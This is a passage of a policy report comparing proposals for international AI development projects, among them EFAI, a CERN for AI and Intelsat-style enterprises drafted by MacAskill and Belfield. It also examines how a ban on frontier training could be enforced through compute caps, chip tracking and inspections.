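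Open models are the most serious alternative. Popa-Fabre and colleagues put them more than six months behind closed models in general, but only about three months behind in some capabilities. For many uses, a delay of a few months hardly matters. The case against relying on open models therefore rests mostly on the forecast that security agencies will press companies to stop publishing weights as models become more dangerous. Licence restrictions, such as Meta's ban on most military uses of Llama, are a smaller problem. The forecast is plausible, but the security agencies of the partnership's members would have the same reason to keep its models from other countries.

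The partners would pool compute, people and data. Sharing makes most sense for training, because training a model costs the same whether one country or twenty use it. The cost of running it rises with the number of users, so each country could pay for its own use. The partners would also share the cost of paying experts to label data, and could combine data sets from their industries.

To show that the partnership could find the researchers it needs, Popa-Fabre and colleagues calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers either come from countries other than the United States and China or work in them. The figure includes Canadian and French researchers at American companies, so it measures how many people the partnership might persuade to return and is little guide to how many it could hire.

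The partnership would have a few central sites, fewer than it has members. Members would contribute money, computing facilities, data or staff, and could receive licensing rights in proportion. They would supervise the partnership, but its appointed leaders would be free to act quickly. Popa-Fabre and colleagues leave the founders to decide who belongs, how they vote, and whether to license the models or publish them. CERN's rule of one vote per state might be hard to keep if large contributors could lose expensive technology in a vote. CERN's publication rule would not work because members would have to share trade secrets, which AI developers rely on more than patents.

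The partnership would look for better algorithms and concentrate on reliable AI for industries and governments that cannot risk errors, rather than try to match American spending in the short term. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, also recommends that middle powers try different approaches together, perhaps in robotics. Leicht disagrees. He prefers deals that secure access to American AI, but argues that a country set on independence must compete using methods already known to work. He dismisses anything less as "sovereignty theatre". Unproven research is cheaper to start, but the members will need American or Chinese models until it succeeds.

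### What governments had set up by December 2026

The closest thing to such a partnership is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched it in Paris on 2 December 2026 with the European Commission's support, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The founders plan a non-profit laboratory that would hire researchers and choose its own projects. A consortium of states would own it and give it time on public computers.

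Private partners have promised €800 million of the more than €1 billion announced, to be provided over five years and partly as computing time and engineering help. The two named partners are the American chip designer AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. The seven states are still considering whether to contribute 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips used for AI. That is equal to about 11,400 processors running around the clock, roughly half as many as Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has. The governments have not yet formed the consortium.

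Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes EFAI as a laboratory for frontier models that should open in the second quarter of 2027. The planned research covers models of the physical world, new training methods and tools for scientific discovery, which makes it less like the work of OpenAI or Anthropic than the term "frontier models" suggests. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* reports that the laboratory is meant to go beyond today's large language models. EFAI is a serious public research project with private pledges, but it is not yet a working laboratory or a European equivalent of the American companies.

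The EU's other schemes are further from jointly building advanced AI. By April 2026 it had 19 AI factories, which give researchers and start-ups time on supercomputers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. It was still collecting expressions of interest in the larger gigafactories, and had received 76 for sites in 16 countries. Separately, DFKI and Inria, the main German and French public institutes for AI and computing research, agreed in June to found a joint centre with offices in Berlin, Saarbrücken and Paris. The centre was due to open by the end of the year and would work mostly on AI for German and French industry, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Deutschland und Frankreich gründen KI-Zentrum*.

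RAISE, an EU programme for AI in science, shows how a plan for a laboratory can shrink. The Centre for Future Generations wanted RAISE to have its own research teams and a large central pool of compute, and to work on projects such as more trustworthy general-purpose models. In October 2026, the Commission launched a pledging scheme under that name. The Brussels Times reported in *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* that the scheme asks companies and foundations to offer researchers money, software and computing time. The scheme also includes three online platforms, and under it CERN and the French company Mistral are to develop a large AI model for physics.

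EFAI's consortium should be open to more countries, but Britain, Canada, Japan and India were not among its founders. ECFR's proposed club would include all four, along with Australia and South Korea. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*, an opinion article, suggests an alliance of India, France and Japan, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to promote cooperation among middle powers. None of these proposals is a government commitment.

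The politics of the Paris launch were also closer to Popa-Fabre's argument about dependency than to Ho's about safety. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). President Macron spoke of a race that Europe could win.

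### Whether an inspectorate should come first

Some campaigners for binding limits on AI think a CERN for AI is a distraction. They argue that governments are likely to fund a new laboratory that would be trying to catch up, and that this would do little to stop others from building dangerous systems. Merging the leading companies during a pause might help, but the companies are unlikely to agree to merge. These campaigners think the world lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research, so governments should first agree on "red lines" that no developer may cross, and then set up a body like the IAEA to check compliance.

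The campaigners point out that treaties often begin with a general commitment. Countries signed a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and agreed on specific limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Nuclear history is a weaker precedent for this order, because states created the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty set the limits it would police.

Supporters of a CERN for AI can reply that it would make an inspectorate easier to establish. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, proposed the two together. Under its plan, only countries that made verifiable commitments to safe computing could import large numbers of chips. A joint laboratory would carry out frontier training in one facility and share its models under the inspectors' supervision. Ho and colleagues likewise suggest offering access to the Collaborative's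 AI as a reward for accepting safety rules. That would give states without leading AI companies something in return for opening their data centres to inspectors.

This reply works only if the laboratory has models that states want and cannot easily get elsewhere. EFAI will not have such models soon, and the Future of Life Institute's plan would need governments to move frontier training out of the companies. A safety laboratory could help much earlier, by training inspectors and developing ways to test models without exposing trade secrets. Middle powers do not need their own frontier models to provide independent evaluation or neutral verification. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for funding proposals worth about $10 million, lists both among the useful roles for these countries.

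The objection is therefore convincing against a catch-up laboratory justified on safety grounds, but weaker against a joint safety laboratory. It does not rebut the case for independence, since an inspectorate would not have restored anyone's access to Fable 5.

### Another competitor

A joint project without an exclusive right to build advanced AI would add to the number of developers unless existing ones joined it. In the MAGIC example, where each developer carries a 5 per cent risk, adding a sixth raises the total risk from about 23 to 26 per cent. Merging all five into one project could reduce the risk. Brundage's plan and the bridge powers' partnership might therefore have opposite effects on risk, although both take CERN as a model.

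The increase would be smaller if the new laboratory stayed behind the leaders, since it would mostly repeat what they had already done, but it would then do less to free its members from dependency. If it reached the frontier, it would give them real bargaining power but would also be one more organisation able to make a catastrophic mistake.

A public laboratory might still be a safer competitor than a company. Popa-Fabre and colleagues argue that it would have no duty to pursue short-term profit, and that companies competing with it for scarce researchers might have to behave more responsibly. Ho and colleagues think a neutral coalition with advanced AI could make a race between states less dangerous, because falling behind would matter less. These effects are possible, but no comparable AI laboratory exists to show how large they would be.

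Public owners would also put pressure on the laboratory. Popa-Fabre and colleagues promise members stronger economies and militaries, and ministers who had paid for those benefits might be as impatient as shareholders. CERN has avoided much of this pressure because it does no military work and has few commercial rivals. It came to lead high-energy physics without an exclusive right to the research, partly because the US Congress cancelled a larger American collider in 1993. No government can expect the leading AI companies to leave their field, because their products earn money.

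A laboratory could speed up the leading AI companies without catching up with them. EFAI's founders favour open science but have not said what they will publish. If the laboratory published a much more efficient training method, American companies with far more compute could be the first to use it at scale. Ho and colleagues propose a rule for their safety project that would reduce this problem, under which the project would publish what makes AI safer and share other valuable discoveries only among its members. The laboratory would need to apply that rule before it published anything, but some safety research also shows how to build more capable systems, as MAGIC's designers found.

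## A jointly owned multinational enterprise on the model of Intelsat

Governments could jointly own an AI developer as a business that sells a service and pays its owners a return, unlike CERN, which relies on its members' contributions and gives its results away. Governments did this with communications satellites through Intelsat. The United States controlled Intelsat at first, but nine years later accepted a much smaller share of the votes.

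### How Intelsat worked

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man into space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a Moon landing and a global satellite network, and Kennedy announced both plans the next month. Officials hoped the network would spread American influence in developing countries. They also wanted to keep AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, from gaining a satellite monopoly, according to Forethought's 2025 report, which proposes Intelsat as a model for developing AGI.

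Congress gave the job to a new private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation, which opened on 1 February 1963 (COMSAT 1978). Telecommunications carriers held half its shares and the public held the rest. The US president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

The US government kept the Intelsat talks away from the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to demand one vote per state. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc, and the Americans brought in Canada, Japan and Australia to counterbalance them. The countries signed an interim agreement on 20 August 1964. Eleven signatures took effect at once, including those of Britain, Japan and the Vatican, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010). The list of parties in UK Parliament's *Special Agreement concluded pursuant to Article II of the Agreement* shows that Algeria,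 Cameroon, Indonesia and many others joined later.

Intelsat's members invested capital and paid for their use of the satellites. In return they received the service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. Each member's companies could also win contracts in proportion to its investment, provided their price and quality were competitive. COMSAT managed the system and hired other firms to develop the technology. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

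Votes depended on expected use, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States used the most, so it had the most votes. New members could together hold at most 17 per cent of the votes, and the founders' shares shrank proportionally as new members joined. Forethought says the American share started at 60.1 per cent and was never less than 50.5 per cent. Those figures don't quite match, because giving new members 17 per cent would reduce a 60.1 per cent share to 49.9 per cent. A starting share of about 61 per cent would fit better.

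The United States held a majority of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and satellites, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

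The interim agreement obliged the United States to call a conference on permanent terms, and talks began in 1969. The permanent agreement came into force on 12 February 1973, according to *国際電気通信衛星機構（ITSO）* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The agreement created an assembly in which each country had one vote, while a board of governors with weighted votes ran the business. Intelsat gradually took over management from COMSAT.

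The board's voting rules, in JAXA's *Article IX*, ended the American veto. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. A substantive decision could pass with two thirds of the votes if at least four governors were in favour. It could also pass with the support of all but three governors, however few votes those in favour held. On a board of 24, for example, 21 governors could overrule the United States and two allies. The United States needed three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking a decision.

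Intelsat lost its dominance as customers moved to domestic satellites, regional systems and then fibre-optic cables. The end of the Cold War also weakened America's interest in using satellites to win over developing countries. The member states privatised the business in 2001.

### What the members gained

Forethought concludes that Intelsat left both the United States and its allies better off than if the United States had acted alone. The United States got a global network within five years of the interim agreement, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Intelsat also chose the kind of satellite the American government wanted, which stays above one point on the Earth and which poorer countries could use with simpler equipment. AT&T was developing satellites in medium orbits, which needed expensive ground stations.

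The allies gained access to technology they could not yet build and a say in how Intelsat ran it. The Europeans had considered threatening to set up a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They had little bargaining power, yet the Americans had decided to involve other countries before consulting any of them.

Forethought calls Intelsat a "proof of concept" for joint ownership of a strategically important technology. It is good evidence that an American government can choose to share such a technology, but the government's reasons for sharing satellite communications apply less well to AI. It wanted a propaganda victory among developing countries, which it could not win by imposing a system on them. It also needed foreign ground stations and internationally agreed radio frequencies. An AI company can sell access over the internet without asking each customer's government to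 build anything.

The United States depends on its allies for AI chips much more than it did for satellites. The Dutch company ASML makes essential machines for chip factories, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. Forethought expects this to get allies a better deal, though it might also make the talks slower than those in 1964, when the Europeans had few alternatives.

Military use is a bigger problem for the comparison. Armed forces built their own classified satellites, so Intelsat could succeed as a commercial system without sharing the most sensitive technology. But the same general-purpose AI could serve a company, an army or an intelligence agency. Forethought accepts that this would make the United States less willing to share AGI, and suggests limiting full technical access to a few close allies.

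The promise of later negotiations would also be worth less. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States could trade future influence for control of the early decisions. With AGI, the early decisions might determine who holds power afterwards, and a country whose lead was growing would have little reason to honour a promise to share it.

### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

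In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, drafted a treaty modelled on Intelsat. The nine founders would be the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that matter to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries and companies worth more than $1 trillion could join later by buying shares.

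The enterprise would own the models but hire one or more existing companies to develop them. MacAskill wants it to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI closer, even though the project is meant partly to slow AI development. He reasons that a project far ahead of its rivals would be able to stop at the most dangerous points. Speeding up is worthwhile only if the project does stop and no rival catches up in the meantime.

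Members would need the enterprise's permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit that MAGIC's designers suggested in 2023. Inspectors would also check that the training did not enable the model to automate much of AI research. A company could still train a very large model, such as one for medicine, if it met both conditions. The ban is therefore narrower than in MacAskill's own summary, where members stop all frontier training outside the enterprise. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a companion argument for limiting only the most dangerous capabilities and promoting useful ones, such as forecasting, but leaves open whether developers could separate the two.

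Countries outside the enterprise could be "in good standing" if they verifiably followed the training rule and did not attack its members, by computer or otherwise. They would then receive:

- 10 per cent of the equity between them, half of it divided equally among countries and half according to population;
- the right to buy access to models that the enterprise had opened to outside users, and to trade in products developed with AI;
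- a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty or to persecute people on their soil;
- a fair share of "newly-valuable resources", which the draft does not define.

Only members could buy the most advanced chips. A country that lost its good standing would lose the benefits of membership and all AI-related trade. Losing that trade could be a severe penalty if AI ran much of the economy, but a weaker one for a country that already had strong models and its own chip industry.

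The terms would be temporary, like those of 1964. Members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if an intelligence explosion gave the first AGI project an overwhelming advantage, its governing board could become something close to a world government, and nobody knows how to design one well. Temporary terms would let people think further, with AI's help, before choosing a permanent design.

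Five years may be too long for that purpose. MacAskill describes a scenario in which the efficiency of AI algorithms improves 100,000-fold in a single year. The temporary board could then make most of the important decisions before the permanent negotiations began.

### Who could outvote whom

The United States would own 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would own 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing would own 10 per cent, and later buyers could take up the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals would have none.

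Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. They include choosing which company builds the AI, limiting the values its developers may give it, deploying a model, publishing its weights, deciding whether a country is in good standing and amending the treaty. In his summary, MacAskill adds that at least two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) must also agree to major decisions.

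The effect of the two-thirds rule depends on which shares vote. Forethought's draft ties votes to equity and explicitly denies them only to companies and individuals, which suggests that countries in good standing would have votes. But it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which these countries would not have. The table shows the possibilities, assuming that companies or countries have bought the whole 23 per cent.

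| Who votes, apart from the founders | Voting equity | US share of votes | Could the US alone reach two thirds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries in good standing, and later buyers that are all countries | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| Later buyers that are all countries | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| Countries in good standing; companies hold the other 23 | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Nobody; companies hold the 23 | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

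In each case the United States could block a major decision, because all the other voters together would have at most 48 per cent. If all the equity is voted, the United States could not pass one alone. The nine founders together would have 67 per cent, just above the required 66.7, so they could overrule every other country. If even one founder dissented, the rest would probably need outside support.

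If companies, which have no votes, own the 23 per cent, the American share of the vote rises to 52/77, or 67.5 per cent, which satisfies the two-thirds rule without anyone else's vote. The United States reaches two thirds as soon as 22 of the 100 units of equity carry no vote. If countries in good standing have no votes either, companies need to buy only 12 of the 23 units for the United States to reach two thirds.

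The problem could also arise on the first day. MacAskill wants to sell the 23 per cent in stages to pay for successive training runs. If unsold shares don't vote, the United States would start with at least 67.5 per cent of the vote, while members were choosing a developer and setting limits on the AI's values.

The only restraint on the United States would then be the need for support from five of the other eight founders, any four of whom could block it. However, MacAskill's draft treaty omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the votes. If countries signed that text, the United States might be able to act alone in deciding what values the AI should have, deploying it and then amending the treaty.

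This is probably an oversight, since one of MacAskill's main aims is to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence. The drafters could easily correct it by adding the founders' test to the treaty or borrowing Intelsat's original rule, which required a fixed percentage of votes in addition to the American ones. Under that rule, shares without votes could never give the United States the power to act alone.

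A more serious gap is that the list of major decisions omits starting a training run and using a model internally for AI research. A "responsible scaling policy", a set of safety rules that tighten as models become more capable, would need two thirds of the votes and could cover both activities. If it didn't, the United States could begin an intelligence explosion by simple majority and consult its partners only when it wanted to deploy the results. MacAskill would also split up the encrypted weights and give founders the means to shut down the data centres, so they would not have to rely on votes alone.

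The American share would also not fall as it did in Intelsat. Intelsat's permanent agreement tied votes to use, so a country gained influence as it used the satellites more. Under MacAskill's plan, an ally that became a heavy user of the enterprise's AI would gain no votes. Forethought wants voting power fixed because a country might otherwise seize control after AGI by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. It would weight the votes because equal votes for every state would give people in about a hundred small countries at least 100 times as much power each as Americans. These are reasons not to allocate votes by population or equally among countries, but they don't explain why the United States should keep 52 per cent. MacAskill justifies that figure by arguing that the United States would probably not accept less.

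### Belfield's allied partnership

Haydn Belfield, of the University of Cambridge, proposes a less formal arrangement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, in which the United States would lead a partnership of allied governments and Western AI companies. He compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which Lockheed Martin was the main contractor and allied countries shared the costs. The countries were divided into three tiers, which determined how much technology they received, which contracts they could bid for and how soon they got the aircraft. Belfield admits that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

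He judges such a partnership by seven standards. It should be:

- legitimate, so that people widely accept its decisions as fair and share in the benefits;
- secure against theft;
- safe, with no release until tests show that a system will not cause a catastrophe;
- non-adversarial, meaning that it avoids a race in which developers cut corners;
- peaceful, so that rival states are less likely to respond with force;
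- not prone to misuse by the people who control the AI, especially against democracy;
- feasible.

He then ranks three options on each standard.

| Option | Best on | Second on | Worst on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Feasibility | Avoiding a race, peace, resistance to misuse | Legitimacy, security, safety |
| National project | Security | Legitimacy, safety, feasibility | Avoiding a race, peace, resistance to misuse |
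| US-led allied partnership | Legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peace, resistance to misuse | Security | Feasibility |

The partnership ranks first on five of the seven standards, but the table overstates its strength. The rankings are Belfield's judgements, and they show the order of the options but not how far apart they are. Several standards also overlap, since a project that avoids a race will usually be more peaceful too. The partnership ranks last on feasibility, which deserves more than a seventh of the weight because a project that never starts brings none of the other benefits. Belfield presents the rankings as a contribution to the debate and does not claim to settle it.

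Belfield's partnership would give the allies less formal power than MacAskill's enterprise. The United States would consult them, but they would probably have no votes. They could raise objections and, if those failed, withdraw their money, staff or chip-making equipment. That threat would be strongest before the project had bought its chips. He would put the computers in the United States under American security, so an ally that left later could not take them home, whereas MacAskill would place half the computing power in other founding countries.

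Belfield also rejects a direct ban on private frontier training. The partnership would order the next generation of AI chips in advance and train a pilot model on them. If the pilot went well, the partnership would buy each new generation, making that decision every year or two. Chip suppliers would give it priority and might eventually sell their newest chips only to the partnership for a set period. Companies could buy older chips once the partnership had moved to newer ones. They could also train smaller models or adapt the partnership's, and those that wanted to work at the frontier could join the partnership.

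This could give the partnership an exclusive right in practice without a treaty granting one. It would also be easier to reverse than a permanent monopoly, because members could decline to buy the next set of chips. But the partnership's control over frontier development would weaken if better algorithms let companies do the same work on older hardware.

Taiwan would be a partner under Belfield's plan because its chip factories are indispensable. MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, but would let it join later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization. He suggests it might get cheaper shares in return for providing chip factories. The enterprise would depend on Taiwan's factories without giving Taiwan a founder's vote, which would make sense only if China were likely to join.

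### The countries outside

MacAskill's nine founders have about 9 per cent of the world's population but would hold 67 per cent of the equity. If the eight smaller founders split their portion equally, New Zealand would have 1.9 per cent. India, with more than 250 times New Zealand's population, would receive about 1 per cent if every country outside the founding group were in good standing. India could buy more, but it would need more than 1 per cent of the investment to get a seat on the board.

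Forethought gives three reasons for preferring a coalition of democracies to a world body. First, a world body is unlikely to be feasible, because the United States would have to give up a lot of power. Second, its additional long-term benefits might be small. Moving from one ruler to a system that represents a hundred million people increases representation by a factor of 100 million, while extending it to everyone increases it by a much smaller factor. Third, a world body might make authoritarian rule more likely. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

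The argument about representation is a good reason to prefer a coalition to a dictatorship, but it would not satisfy someone in Brazil or Nigeria whose government had no vote. A preference for democracies also does not explain why India and France are missing from the nine founders, which MacAskill chose for their intelligence ties and their place in the chip industry. Of the seven European countries that launched EFAI in December 2026, only Germany and the Netherlands would be founders.

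Other countries in good standing would get money and access but little security. The members would decide whether a country was in good standing, and that country might have no vote. The draft names no court where it could appeal and provides no way to enforce the promise to respect other countries' sovereignty if the enterprise became strong enough to ignore them.

China would face the hardest choice. It could join as an ordinary member, but its companies would need the enterprise's permission for their largest training runs. If all the equity voted, China could not block a major decision even if it bought the whole 23 per cent and won the votes of every country in good standing. That would give it 33 per cent, just short of the third it would need. It is hard to see why a Chinese government that believed AGI was important would accept this.

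Intelsat's history is a poor guide to what would happen if China were left out. The Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat and helped set up a competing system, but most Soviet long-distance communications were domestic, and the system remained small. A rival satellite network also posed little danger to anyone, whereas a Chinese AGI project could be large and dangerous, and the enterprise might give China another reason to hurry. Forethought recognises that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war, but thinks a small group of allies is more feasible.

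Belfield would exclude China from his partnership because of the risk of espionage, but he thinks a partnership would alarm China less than an American national project. A president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack with so many allies and companies involved. The partners would also have to tell one another about their training runs and safety tests, and could pass some of this information to China. Both would help, but China would have to trust reports from a group whose members had also agreed to deny it advanced chips.

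### What depends on American consent

Neither plan can begin without the United States, and both leave it in charge of daily business, in MacAskill's case deliberately. His core idea, according to Forethought, is that most of the benefits of an international project come from giving other countries influence over a few important decisions. Day-to-day American control would make the enterprise quicker to act and easier for Washington to accept.

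The approach is sensible if the short list contains the right decisions and the United States obeys the result. American conduct in 2026 gives reason to doubt that it would, because officials restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with little thought for allies. Under MacAskill's plan, officials like these would have to ask partners such as Germany or South Korea before deploying a new model. The plan also lets the other founders shut down American data centres to stop the United States from taking over the project, but MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse to allow this.

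If the voting rules were repaired, the partners' votes would protect them against some abuses even with an American veto, but would not give them much power to set the project's direction. Four founders could stop a president from deploying an AI loyal to one person, which they could not do in a purely national project, but they could not make the United States build something safer or share its benefits more widely.

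MacAskill calls an international project the most desirable feasible option, but says he is not confident of this. He worries that such an unusual institution might decide badly, become bureaucratic or concentrate too much power, and that well-regulated private companies might do better. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant since writing the first draft. He now gives more weight to the possibility that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to make AI behave as intended. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly.

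MacAskill also expects the politics to be unfavourable. An international project is most likely if American leaders believe that an intelligence explosion could happen soon, but he thinks they are more likely to see AI as important in the way electricity or the internet was. He has no current plans to continue this line of research. Although he was sure that many details of the design were wrong, he published it so that governments would have something to work from if an event suddenly changed their minds.

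## Whether a ban on development elsewhere can be enforced

MacAskill's enterprise could not safely stop at a dangerous point if an outside company were free to train an equally capable model. A single sealed site like MAGIC depends even more on a ban, because its main advantage is that nobody else is building advanced AI. The Multi-Sovereign strategy and the draft treaties that would prohibit superintelligence altogether also need a ban.

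Other designs need much less enforcement. EFAI, a bridge-powers partnership or a CERN for AI could do its work while companies kept competing. A government that directs private companies only has to enforce its rules at home, where it already has police, courts and tax records. A national project could also begin without a ban, and could come close to a domestic monopoly by taking the chips. But Aschenbrenner wants it to use part of its lead to work on safety, which would be risky while foreign rivals kept training. Belfield's allied partnership would face the same problem.

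To stop outside development, governments would have to define what is banned, find AI chips, check how they are being used and respond when someone cheats.

### Defining the forbidden act

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before someone trains it, so draft treaties limit compute instead of capabilities. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that enforced four main limits:

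- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may add more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to an existing model.
- Any training run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that it uses only methods on an approved list.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility.

The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the last rule would affect few individuals. The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

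The main cap in MIRI's proposal, 10²⁴ FLOP, is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was only near the frontier in 2025, took about three times as much compute. MIRI's team wanted a wide margin because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets its cap ten times higher, at 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would both allow 10²⁷. Aguirre would also limit AI systems to 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the output of 100,000 H100s.

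### Finding the chips

Controlling new chips is the easier part of enforcing a ban, because few companies can make them. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and three firms dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips need. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, while each product that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59. Inspectors could therefore follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If inspectors couldn't do this, governments could halt production. The main complication is China's growing chip industry.

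The chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from the research organisation Epoch AI on 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but identified facilities housing only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave around a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. MIRI's team estimates that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

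Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. About 10,000 H100 chips draw 10 megawatts and need cooling towers or big chillers, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. One image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every one below. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a shipping container. Electricity records are also of limited use, because smelters and cryptocurrency mines draw large, steady loads too.

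A government could try to hide a larger site, for example underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could put 100,000 H100s on the seabed, but that maintaining them during a long training run would be extremely difficult. This would make sense only for a government that cared more about secrecy than cost or speed. Investigators would do best to watch the few firms that make large pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. On land, supplying electricity covertly might be less of an obstacle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply.

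The cap determines how much these gaps matter. The table uses MIRI's estimates of how long a cluster would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and multiplies them by 1,000 for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Hidden cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | Chance of detection by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | 117 days | High, unless the owner disguises it |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 3.2 years | Fairly high, unless the owner disguises it |
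| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Low |
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years | Almost none |

Under MIRI's cap, a site too small for satellites to identify could complete a forbidden run in twelve days. Under the higher cap, a forbidden run would take more than three years even on 10,000 chips, and a secret involving so much equipment and so many people might well leak in that time. A high cap is much easier to enforce, but it allows much more capable models.

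MIRI's team proposes a treaty that would ban possession of any undeclared cluster above 16 H100s, so inspectors would not have to catch a cluster in the middle of a training run. But they would have to find clusters small enough to fit in an ordinary room. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to locate all clusters above that limit and move them into declared facilities, while its appendix expects the search for the smallest to take two years.

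For sites of that size, people and records are better sources than satellites. Sales records show who bought the chips, and construction workers and cooling engineers know where they went. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also lists suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment as a source. The MIRI treaty would protect whistleblowers and offer asylum to them and their families. It would also let officials interview leading AI researchers and keep track of their jobs. MIRI estimates that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers. A few hundred may be critical to frontier work, so a secret project that recruited many of them would be hard to hide.

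Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They warn that their figure for what satellites can detect relies on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Developers are also getting better at splitting a training run among several small clusters, which would help anyone trying to avoid building one conspicuous site.

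### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where a cluster is, their job becomes easier. They can count the chips, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure electricity use and network traffic. They can ask the operator what it ran and repeat a sample of the work to see whether the results match. Training a model usually requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished one does, so connecting the chips with slow cables could prevent large training runs while still allowing finished models to run. If inspectors were still unsure, they could have the power switched off and stay to make sure it stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten think these measures would be enough to control declared sites.

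The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, already works on this scale, monitoring more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But data centres hold trade secrets, personal data and sometimes military information that their owners would not want foreign inspectors to see.

Several technical proposals would reduce the need for people on site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster for later checks, so neither country would have to trust the other's processors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) covers chips that could report their location or provide trustworthy measurements of their workload without exposing private data.

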